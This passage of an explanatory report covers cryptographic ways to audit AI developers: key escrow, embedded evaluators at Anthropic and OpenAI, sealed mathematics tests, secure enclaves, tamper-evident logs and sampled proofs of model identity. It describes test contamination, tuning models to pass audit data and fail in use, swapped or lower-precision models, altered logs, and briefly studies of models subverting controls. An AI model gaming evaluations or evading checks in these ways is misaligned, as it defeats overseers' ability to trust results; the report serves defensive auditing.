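where t_e is the time of the event and t_c is the time at which the auditor receives the commitment. With hourly commitments, W is 50 minutes in the example. If the customer complains at 14:00, the commitment is already four hours old. With a single commitment at midnight, the developer would have another ten hours after the complaint to adjust its log. The disclosure delay Θ does not appear in the formula.

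A developer that notices the deletion at 09:11 can still commit to a false entry, but it must do so without knowing what the customer kept or what another log recorded.

Disclosing the key can help a dishonest developer, which can then disown an embarrassing entry by claiming that somebody else computed the tag. An auditor who recorded that the entry arrived before the key was disclosed can tell that the claim is false, but she may have trouble convincing a court. A digital signature would avoid this problem, and the bandwidth that TESLA saves hardly matters between two organisations with an internet connection.

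Galileo's argument for short tags also depends on the forger not knowing the key. It does not apply to a developer who knows the key, so a short tag cannot replace a full-length commitment.

A limited search found no published proposal that applies TESLA itself to AI audits. Given the alternatives, this is not very surprising.

### Giving the key to someone else

The smart tachograph in EU trucks is closer to an audit than most uses of OSNMA, because the haulier may want to falsify the record. Galileo holds the keys, so the haulier cannot tag false navigation data before the keys are released. An AI audit could likewise give the key to someone other than the developer. But that key holder would tag entries the developer had written, whereas Galileo writes the data it tags.

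The table compares three possible key holders. It assumes that the tagged entry reaches whoever checks it before the key is public.

| Who holds the key | Whose alterations a valid tag rules out | Who can still get a valid tag on a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | outsiders and the evaluator | the developer |
| The evaluator | outsiders, and the developer once the evaluator has tagged the entry | the evaluator, or a developer that submits a false entry in the first place |
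| A third party | outsiders, and both the developer and the evaluator once the third party has tagged the entry | the third party, anyone it helps, or a developer that submits a false entry in the first place |

In none of the three cases does the tag make the developer's original entry true.

An evaluator that tags log entries as they arrive can tell later whether the developer has changed them. If nobody else needs to check, the evaluator never has to disclose the key, and an ordinary authentication code is enough. Disclosure becomes useful when a regulator or the public also wants to check. They then have to trust the evaluator, which could have tagged a damaging entry that the developer never wrote. The developer therefore has reason to want its own protection, such as a hash of the log stored elsewhere.

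An evaluator that holds the key also becomes worth attacking. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and failed to get internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Neither incident involved an audit key, but they suggest that moving a secret out of the developer's hands exchanges one risk for another.

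If a third party holds the key, neither the developer nor the evaluator can rewrite the log alone, but each has to trust the third party not to side with the other. The missile-silo system of the 1970s, which used Russian and American encryption devices, reduced this kind of dependence.

However, a third party that receives an entry or its hash in order to tag it could simply record the hash and the time instead. This is called anchoring, and it needs no secret key. Having an outside party hold a secret key has a clearer purpose when the material itself must stay encrypted for a while, as in Galileo's SAS. A developer that has handed over encrypted records and no longer controls the key cannot refuse to open them when the results are embarrassing.

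### A model in escrow

One published proposal applies this idea to whole AI models to address two gaps in current practice. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that reports safety test results. Outsiders cannot confirm that the tested model is the one they are using or that the test transcript is complete.

Under the proposal, the name of each released version of a model would include a hash, so that a silent change of model would change the name. The developer would run the system-card tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify which software it ran. It would keep the full transcripts and hashes of the inputs there in a form that nobody can alter. Finally, the developer would place an exact copy of the model in escrow, on a reveal schedule it had committed to in advance.

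The suggested time to reveal the sealed model is when publicly available models surpass it on every risk that the developer tracks. By then, releasing it should add little danger. Anyone could then hash the model, compare the hash with the name under which the developer had sold it, and rerun the tests. The rerun has to use software that always gives the same output for the same input, because otherwise a difference in results would prove nothing. Before the reveal, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the committed model had produced particular outputs.

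As with logs, the early hash binds the developer. If a developer publishes a model's hash on release day and later puts a better-behaved model into escrow, the hashes will not match. Escrow also ensures, as a hash alone cannot, that the evidence will still exist outside the developer's control when it is time to open it.

The trigger for releasing the model is harder to apply than Galileo's timetable. A receiver can calculate to the second when Galileo will release a key, but someone has to judge whether public models have caught up on every risk, and the developer may disagree. An early leak would also do more damage, because a stolen model can be used indefinitely, whereas a stolen tag key can be used to forge messages only until its scheduled release. The protected environment also would not reveal tests that the developer ran elsewhere and did not disclose.

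### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside party that receives commitments has to be independent of the developer and able to tell the public when something does not match. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both made agreements with evaluators who might fill that role.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to give a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators can see this information and report their conclusions. It also states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

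EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. The company compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners, which is a little generous because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators.

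The new terms improve on the earlier agreement under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review, although it made no redactions.

Redaction mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than a list of predefined categories. In return, METR had the right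 to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but for much of the evidence they have to rely on METR's judgement, which is a lot to ask because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

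OpenAI's programme is more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choice but argues that the programme does not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

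Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. It says the pilot's access is not comparable to employee-like access.

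Transluce's full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This resembles escrow because someone other than the company's managers will hold the full text. But the committee is part of the foundation's board and has no published date for sharing the document with anyone else.

Apollo Research has a larger team and more time. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, in tests and in internal use. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not to request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo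 can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Critics object most strongly to the limits on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*,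 2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that this could prevent a definitive finding.

These restrictions affect what an evaluator can learn about records that a developer has altered or left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audits at the highest levels of assurance include ways to detect whether a company has withheld, manipulated or selectively disclosed information. Its suggestions include sampling logs at random, comparing public and private documents, and providing protected channels for whistleblowers. Employees who can speak freely to an assessor may reveal omissions that hashes would not detect.

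The timing of access also matters. Transluce will review many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. Without commitments made during those runs, it cannot tell from the transcripts alone whether anyone has edited them since. Apollo's team will be present while OpenAI uses its models internally, so it could in principle see some records soon after they appear.

Publication should be a smaller obstacle when an evaluator is only checking whether a log matches its commitment, because the evaluator can report a mismatch without revealing what the log contains. Anthropic could not veto such a finding, and under Apollo's terms OpenAI could not ask for its removal merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI might still delay the finding, since its principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*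 (Constantin, 2026).

The larger difficulty is that a team that leaves after six weeks or four months cannot receive the developer's hash commitments for the rest of the year. The developer could rewrite any log from that period that it had not committed to elsewhere. An outside organisation could receive the hashes permanently with far less access than the evaluators are now negotiating for, because it would not need a desk in the developer's office, access to its models or conversations with its staff.

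## Tests and answers kept sealed until AI systems have committed

A developer can get a misleading test score without altering any log. A high score may reflect memory instead of ability if the model saw the questions during training. A developer who tries many versions of a model and reports only the best gets an inflated score, even though every answer is genuine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of both problems. Xu and colleagues found strong signs that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Singh and colleagues found that one leading developer had tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer.

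A sealed test guards against this by keeping the questions or answers secret until the systems under test, or their responses, can no longer change. In Galileo's SAS, the receiver similarly records its snapshot before the key is disclosed. The AI tests use no TESLA tags or key chains, but some publish encrypted files or hashes first and reveal the contents later.

### First Proof and its encrypted answers

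On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which contains ten questions from their own research, in fields from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. They wanted to find out whether AI systems could solve such questions without an expert's help. The mathematicians had already solved each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less and had kept the proofs off the internet. They posted their answers encrypted and released the key at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 13 February.

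The rules let AI systems search the internet, so the organisers encrypted the official proofs. As long as the key stayed secret, a search could not reveal them. Posting the encrypted file early also helped the organisers show that they already had the proofs and had not taken them from an AI system's attempt.

Encrypting a file does not always commit someone to its contents, though. With some ciphers, someone can carefully prepare a file that decrypts to different texts under different keys. This hardly matters for a five-page proof, which experts can check on its merits, but it would matter more for a list of multiple-choice answers.

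OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten questions at midnight, one minute after the key came out. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) mentions no earlier hash, and it is unclear whether the company posted one elsewhere. Without an earlier hash, the attempts fail the timing check a Galileo receiver applies, because they arrived after the key was public.

It is hard to believe that anyone read ten research proofs and wrote ten new ones in a minute. OpenAI also thought at first that its answer to question 2 was probably right, then concluded from the official commentary and other analysis that it was wrong. It would hardly have made that mistake if it had copied the official answer. But this evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI would not have needed it if it had posted a hash that afternoon.

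A hash would not have shown who did the mathematics. First Proof's rules excluded human mathematical input, but nobody verified compliance. OpenAI describes its supervision of the model as limited, but its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented, passed material between it and ChatGPT, and picked the best of a few attempts for some questions. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired", according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026).

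OpenAI was also still training its new model during the test. Only the answers were encrypted, so everyone could read the questions for more than a week. One of the company's researchers recalls that the model could already solve questions 9 and 10 when he first tried it. By OpenAI's estimate, it solved at least three more as training continued. Nothing suggests that the company trained the model on the questions, but the procedure could not have detected such training.

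Encryption also could not hide what was already public. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that a proof almost identical to the answer to question 9 already existed. An archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of the proof for question 1, but the models still failed to complete the proof.

Google's and OpenAI's systems had also processed many of the questions before publication, because the organisers used those companies' models to help choose them. The organisers turned off chat sharing for training, but knew that Google would still keep the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, and possibly longer in some cases.

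The scores from this round are for models from February 2026. In the organisers' tests, public models produced a confident proof for every question, and two were correct. OpenAI first said its internal model had probably solved six questions, then lowered the number to five. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences puts the combined total for all AI systems at six or more and notes that the round was not formally graded.

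### A second batch that the organisers ran themselves

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each team handed over its code and the organisers ran it on ten new questions. The organisers therefore no longer had to rely on participants' accounts of what they had done.

| | First batch, February 2026 | Second batch, May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
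| Who ran the systems | the participants | the organisers |
| When the teams could see the questions | from the start, for over a week | after the test |
| Which models they could use | any, including unreleased ones | public models only |
| Human help during the test | unverified | none after the questions went in |
| Time and attempts | a week, with no limit on attempts | one run of up to 24 hours |
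| Grading | informal online discussion | two or three expert referees per solution |

The organisers started a fresh rented server for each system, copied the code and the questions onto it, and collected the answers and logs at the end. The referees saw the solutions under random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so they did not know which system had written each one.

The teams had not seen the questions, so they could not adjust their code to them. But the code sent the questions over the internet to models on the companies' own servers, where the organisers could not inspect what was running. The organisers call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", which seems fair. The dependence on outside services also left one system without an answer to question 6, after repeated timeouts at OpenAI.

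Outsiders have to trust the organisers more than in February, because the organisers held both the questions and the answers until publication. Several rules support that trust. Contributors could test their questions on AI models beforehand only through a service that kept no data, and they promised not to work for AI companies from March to September. First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI but does not use them to pay its editors or directors. On 10 June it published the questions, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the logs, so other mathematicians can check the grading.

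At least one of the four systems produced a passing solution to seven of the ten questions. A passing solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that seven is a combined total, not any single system's score. ProofCouncil, built mainly by researchers at ETH Zurich, passed six, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). One system solved a question about random processes with a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a question in geometry.

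The answers to question 2 show how much a model can get from published work even when the answer is secret. Richard Schwartz, who set the question, had published a proof of a related result about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved the question by adapting that proof, and one of them followed parts of it line by line, down to the labels, without citing him. Schwartz had expected that an AI system might do this, and said in advance that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could answer fairly quickly. The question therefore tested a system's skill at finding and adapting the right proof rather than its ability to invent one.

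AI systems have improved quickly since June. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten questions of the second batch, nine with full solutions and one with a partial result that met the passing standard. However, the human solutions had been public since 10 June, so this test lacked the secrecy of the original.

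First Proof released a third batch on 14 October 2026, with longer proofs of up to twelve pages. The organisers tested five systems, again with a 24-hour limit and no human help during the run. An incorrect solution could now lose points, while a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness. This scoring can favour a system that reports having no proof over one that presents a wrong proof as correct, and it leaves referees with fewer wrong proofs to read.

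### What one line of the Ramanujan Challenge proves

First Proof encrypted the organisers' answers in February but had no system for recording participants' answers. The Ramanujan Challenge encrypted the organisers' answers and recorded the participants'. Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project that looks for formulas for mathematical constants such as π, published a set of formulas on 1 July and invited proofs until 23:59 UTC on 1 August. The organisers had proofs of some formulas, which they kept encrypted, and the rest were unproved conjectures.

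When an entrant submitted a solution through the website, a public table recorded a name, the SHA-256 hash and the time. The table has about 160 lines. This is one of them, with the middle of the hash left out:

MechMath Agent Team, a87449601bfd…c9dcd718, 2026-07-31 16:01:17 UTC

The line in the table becomes evidence when someone produces the file. If the team publishes its solution in September, anyone can compute the file's SHA-256 hash and compare all 64 characters with the table. If they match, this exact file existed almost 32 hours before the deadline.

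| Question about the published file | What a matching line shows |
|---|---|
| Did it exist by 16:01:17 UTC on 31 July? | yes, if the time in the table is right |
| Has anyone changed it since? | no |
| Did the named team write it? | nothing, since anyone could submit a file under that name |
| Did an AI system do the mathematics? | nothing |
| Is the proof correct? | nothing |

The team has to keep the original file, because recompiling the document could change its creation date and therefore its hash.

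The time in the table comes from the organisers' website, so it provides an independent check on entrants but not on the organisers. As with Anthropic's ledger of security flaws, only a copy that someone else saved at the time could show that the organisers had not added a line or changed a date.

Readers can also use the table to compare files they cannot see. A hash beginning 3ba20131 appears on 16 July and again on 24 July, so the entrant submitted the same file twice. The MechMath team has a second line on 1 August with a different hash, so it submitted a different file, but the hash does not show how much had changed. The last line is timed 00:01:49 on 2 August, so anyone can see that it came after the deadline.

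These hashes fixed the entrants' answers but not the systems that produced them. Entrants had the formulas for a month and could use any model, with as much human help as they liked. However, a proof could rely on an established symbolic mathematics program only if the program was public before 1 July, and the organisers did not treat newly written code as a trusted source of results.

The evaluation gave priority to proofs written for a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that one entrant fully proved the first of the challenge's two main conjectures in Lean, a widely used proof checker. Of the three other Lean submissions for that conjecture, two had major problems and did not state the theorem formally, and one proved only part of it. The second conjecture is still open.

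An unproved conjecture has no official answer to leak, so it avoids the main weakness of a sealed test. But nobody knows beforehand whether a proof is within reach, or whether one exists at all. The organisers promised to credit accepted proofs of open conjectures in order of submission, so a hash with an early time in the table can also support a claim to have been first.

### Why the model has to be fixed before anyone sees the test

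A developer that knows the test questions in advance can produce a model that does well on them and badly on everything else. Luck and colleagues measured this gap for audits in which a company uses a commitment and zero-knowledge proofs to prove that its private model meets a standard on a set of audit data. Their models were over 99% accurate on audit data that the company had seen before committing, but less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind.

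The cryptography worked correctly. The commitment showed that the company had not swapped the model, and the proof showed that this model had achieved its score. Neither showed that the score would hold on anyone else's data. In the insurer example, the model that the auditor had approved could still refuse customers' claims without justification.

Luck and colleagues found the same weakness in models tested for fairness, and even partial knowledge of the audit data could be enough to exploit it. Standard statistical tests did not reliably reveal the problem. Six of the nine published certification schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. Most of their experiments used decision trees, which are simple models, on tables of income, credit and similar data. Their results for neural networks are only preliminary, so the figures of 99% and 30% are not estimates for large language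 models.

There is evidence that language models also do worse on unfamiliar questions, although the gap is smaller. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems to resemble those in a well-known public test. Accuracy fell by up to 13% for some families of models. This drop does not necessarily mean that anyone tried to cheat, whereas Luck and colleagues built models to pass an audit and fail in use.

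The remedy is to change the order of the audit:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor then draws a fresh random sample of test data.
3. The company proves how the committed model performs on that sample.

Suppose the auditor wants a model that is wrong in at most a share t of cases. A random sample gives only an estimate of the true error rate, so the auditor allows a margin δ and passes the model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. If the auditor drew the n test cases independently of the model, then

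chance of a wrong decision ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

A wrong decision here means failing a model whose true error rate is at most t, or passing one whose true error rate is above t + 2δ.

With t = 5%, a margin of 2 percentage points and 10,000 test cases, the auditor passes the model if it gets no more than 7% of the sample wrong. The exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.02² = −8, and 2e⁻⁸ is about 0.0007. A model that is wrong in more than 9% of all cases therefore has less than one chance in a thousand of passing. To halve the margin to 1 point with the same confidence, the auditor needs 40,000 cases.

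None of this holds if the company chose the model after seeing the sample. The formula covers only chance in a random draw, and a company that has seen the sample can choose a model that does well on it. A bigger sample does not help if the company has seen all of it.

An auditor should not reuse a test once the company has learned much of it, because the company's next model will no longer be independent of the test data. Regular audits therefore need a steady supply of new test cases. These cases must also resemble those the model will handle in use, since the guarantee covers only the kind of data the auditor sampled. Sealed tests do not extend easily to claims about how a company trained its model, because the company chooses the training data.

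Some competitions already require teams to submit their systems before they can see the test questions. The organisers of the K Prize, a contest for AI systems that write code, began collecting questions only after the submission deadline, as Konwinski (2025) announced that March in *K Prize round one closed; what's next*. Questions that nobody has collected yet cannot leak from the organisers, so this arrangement needs no encryption. First Proof's second batch was similar in that teams had to submit their code before seeing any questions.

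### The proposal for an LLM Olympiad

Cruz and Aji propose a regular event that would combine sealed questions with frozen systems. They base it on the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose contestants prepare broadly and see the problems only on the day. Participants would know the rules, the scoring and the limits on computing in advance, but not the tasks or even their type, so tuning a model for one kind of question would give little advantage.

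The organisers would invite outsiders to suggest tasks, choose a set and encrypt it. They would publish a hash of the encrypted archive before testing any system. Participants would submit their models by a fixed date, and the organisers would run all of them with the same software and settings. Afterwards the organisers would publish the tasks and the scoring code so that others could repeat the tests.

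The published hash would prevent the organisers from swapping in another archive with easier tasks for a favoured participant after seeing how the systems performed, because the new archive's hash would not match. But the hash could not show whether someone on the task committee had let a participant read the tasks beforehand. To guard against such leaks, Cruz and Aji rely on conflict-of-interest rules and on keeping the number of people with access small. They suggest that people who write tasks should not enter models in the same round.

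A participant can freeze its system more firmly if it hands over the model. Organisers with a complete copy can run it themselves and know that it stays the same. A company with a private model would more likely offer access over the internet and promise not to change the version during the test. The organisers could repeat some questions and look for inconsistent answers, but Cruz and Aji concede that they could not detect a company that secretly sent the questions to a different model. They would therefore report results for the two groups separately, with more confidence in those from models the organisers run themselves.

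If the organisers found an error in the scoring, they would have to disclose it, correct it and rerun every system. A small set of tasks might by chance favour one model's strengths, so Cruz and Aji recommend publishing the score for each task and treating the overall ranking as a snapshot.

This is still a proposal. Cruz and Aji had not run an Olympiad when they published it in March 2026, and they note that a pilot would have to test whether the procedure works. In particular, organisers would have to persuade experts to write difficult tasks in secret for an event with no track record.

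### Keeping the questions secret during the test

In all these tests, somebody eventually publishes the questions or sends them to the company that runs the model, so each set can be used for only one round, even if it took months to write. Some questions, such as those about biological weapons or cyberattacks, may be too dangerous to publish at all. Secure hardware offers a way to test a model without revealing the questions to the company or the model to the testers.

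Trask and colleagues used a secure enclave, a trusted execution environment like the one in the model-escrow proposal. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud provider's computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that even the provider cannot read.
2. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, and signs a report of those hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
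3. The evaluator and the model's owner each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software that they expect. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can replay an old one.
4. The owner uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. The test starts only when both have approved the code.
5. The enclave sends the results to whoever the parties have agreed should receive them, and then shuts down.

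Because the code may contain trade secrets, either party can black out parts of it, as long as software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

In the pilot, the evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions, decrypted the outputs and assessed them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own private questions. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, had used only five sample questions and GPT-2, a small, old and public model.

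The pilot shows that two organisations can do this with material they want to protect, but its guarantee has gaps. Removing all of Google's proprietary code from the test would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also cannot rebuild part of the operating system to confirm its hash.

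Google's multiple roles in the pilot are a bigger concern. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer conspire against the user. In this test, Google owned the model, provided the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The evaluators therefore depended partly on the company they were hiding the questions from. Using a different cloud provider, or having someone other than Google verify the report, would make the separation between the evaluators and Google much more convincing.

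An enclave and a sealed test suit different purposes. The enclave keeps the questions hidden from the developer, so an evaluator can reuse them and fairly compare a later version of the model with an earlier one. But if the questions never become public, outsiders cannot check whether they were reasonable or whether the evaluator marked the answers correctly. First Proof allows these checks by publishing its solutions and referees' reports, but it then needs ten new questions each time.

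The enclave's report also covers only what ran inside the enclave, so a customer who uses Gemini over the internet cannot tell from it whether the public service runs the same model. Like the insurer, the developer could let customers check this by committing to the model and supplying a proof with each answer that the committed model produced it.

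## Checking logged AI behaviour after the fact

A sealed test measures how a system answers questions an examiner chose, but an investigator looking into an accident wants to know what the system did for one customer on one day. The investigator usually has to rely on the developer's log. Cryptographers have known since the early 1990s how to make later changes to a log detectable, and several designs from 2026 apply their methods to AI.

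### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, the hash for record r_i also covers the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

The last hash therefore fixes the whole log. Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that anyone who finds two different logs with the same last hash has also found two different inputs with the same hash, which a good hash function makes infeasible. But a chain is slow to check, because an auditor has to recompute almost all of it to confirm one early record in a log of a million.

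A Merkle tree, which Galileo uses for its public keys, makes this much quicker. For example, the agent that deleted a customer's files at 09:10 might have written four records that hour. To keep the arithmetic simple, each record has a two-digit hash, and hashes a and b combine into the last two digits of 3a + 7b. At 10:00 the developer gives the root, 99, to an outside party. That afternoon the developer changes "deleted" to "archived" in record 3.

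| Part of the tree | Log at 10:00 | Log after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1, "read the request" | 12 | 12 |
| Record 2, "opened the account" | 47 | 47 |
| Record 3, "deleted the files", later "archived the files" | 85 | 18 |
| Record 4, "emailed the customer" | 31 | 31 |
| Records 1 and 2 combined | 65 | 65 |
| Records 3 and 4 combined | 72 | 71 |
| Root | 99 | 92 |

An auditor who hashes the altered log gets 92, so she knows that the developer lodged a different one.

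She can also find out which record changed by asking for each record's inclusion proof, the few hashes that connect it to the root. For record 4, she computes 31 and the developer supplies 85 and 65. She combines 85 with 31 to get 72, then 65 with 72 to get 99, which matches the lodged root. She does not need to see the other three records. For record 3, she hashes the text she has and gets 18. With a real hash function, the developer could not find any hashes that lead from 18 to the lodged root. The developer can still prove records 1, 2 and 4, so she can tell that record 3 was altered.

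A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the earlier one unchanged. Suppose the agent writes two more records in the next hour, with a combined hash of 32. The new root is the last two digits of 3 × 99 + 7 × 32, which is 21. The auditor already has the old root, 99, so the developer only needs to send her 32 for her to confirm the new one. If the developer had built the longer log on the altered record, its root would be 00. With a real hash function, the developer could not find a value that combines with the old root to give the altered log's root.

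These proofs stay short as the log grows. In a tree of a million records, an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof for billions of certificates. The paper also reports that in an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach, a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

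As with a hash chain, the auditor needs a copy of the root that the developer cannot replace. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs, which accept new entries but no changes. If the operator runs the log, the auditor still has to trust the operator.

### Keys that the logger destroys

In the late 1990s, Bellare and Yee, and separately Schneier and Kelsey, designed logs for a computer that someone might later break into. The computer starts with a secret key A₀ and gives a copy to a trusted machine. It tags each record with the current key, computes the next key, and destroys the old one:

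A_{i+1} = H(A_i)

An intruder who takes over after 500 records finds only the current key. The intruder can use it to forge later records but cannot derive earlier keys from it, and so cannot rewrite the first 500. The trusted machine can recompute every key from A₀ and check the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record under its own key, so the trusted machine can let an investigator read some records and not others.

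A TESLA sender computes its chain of keys backwards and publishes them, so anyone can check a message but can also forge an old one. A forward-secure logger computes its keys forwards and destroys them, so only someone with an early key can check or forge old records. Its old tags remain good evidence even without a record of when they arrived, as long as the logger really destroyed its keys and the trusted machine follows the protocol.

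Forward security requires the logger to destroy old keys, which is a problem for AI audits. A developer that runs the logger can keep a copy of every key and rewrite any record. Forward security would protect the developer's log from a hacker, or from an employee who gets access only after an incident, but not from a developer that planned ahead. Depositing a root with an outside party gives protection that does not depend on the developer destroying keys.

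### IMMACULATE: answering before knowing who is asking

A log can be intact and still name the wrong model. Luck's insurer, in the example at the start, supplies a zero-knowledge proof with every decision, but for large language models such proofs are far too slow. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, ask for proof of only a small random sample of answers:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its model in full numerical precision.
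2. With every answer, it sends the user a hash of the model's logits, the scores from which the model picks each token (a word or part of a word). The hash also covers a random number.
3. The auditor sends questions like any other customer, and identifies itself only after it has the answer and the hash.
4. The provider then has to prove how far the logits that it committed to are from those of the published model.

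The provider has to treat every question as a possible audit, because it learns which questions are audits only after it has committed itself by sending the auditor a hash. The auditor receives the hash directly, so it doesn't need a third party to confirm when the hash arrived.

The proof recomputes the answer token by token with the published model and measures the distance between the two sets of scores at each step. It measures a distance because even an honest provider cannot reproduce its own logits exactly. Graphics chips round their results, and the rounding changes with the order of the arithmetic. Guo and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In honest runs, the two sets of scores differed by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.017% of steps. When they ran the same model at lower precision, as a provider might do to save money, the figure was 1.7%.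 When they substituted a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 11%.

A single audit often misses a cheat. In tests on several models, the method caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those computed at lower precision. Repetition makes up for this. Suppose a provider cheats on a tenth of its answers and the auditor catches one in a hundred of those. With 3,000 audits a day, the auditor can expect

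3,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 3

detections. If it raises the alarm at four or more, it has at least a 30% chance of doing so on any one day, and the provider is almost certain to fail within a month. An honest provider would set off the alarm on fewer than one day in ten million. This last figure depends on a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 per answer, which Guo and colleagues had to extrapolate, because they tested only a few thousand answers and saw no false alarms at all.

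The extra work slowed the models down by 1% at most. Generating a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, but this hardly matters when only a few thousand answers out of billions need proofs.

The prototype in *IMMACULATE* computed its proofs inside an Intel secure enclave, although the paper presents the audit as needing no trusted hardware. Its results therefore still depend on the chip's manufacturer. The method also assumes that a provider cheats to save money, so it does not cover providers willing to spend more on computing to deceive. This assumption is reasonable for billing, but less reasonable for a developer that wants to hide dangerous behaviour. Providers may delete the logits after a set period if nobody asks for an audit, so the method is better at checking what a service does now than what it did last year.

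### Mandato: logging what an agent had permission to do

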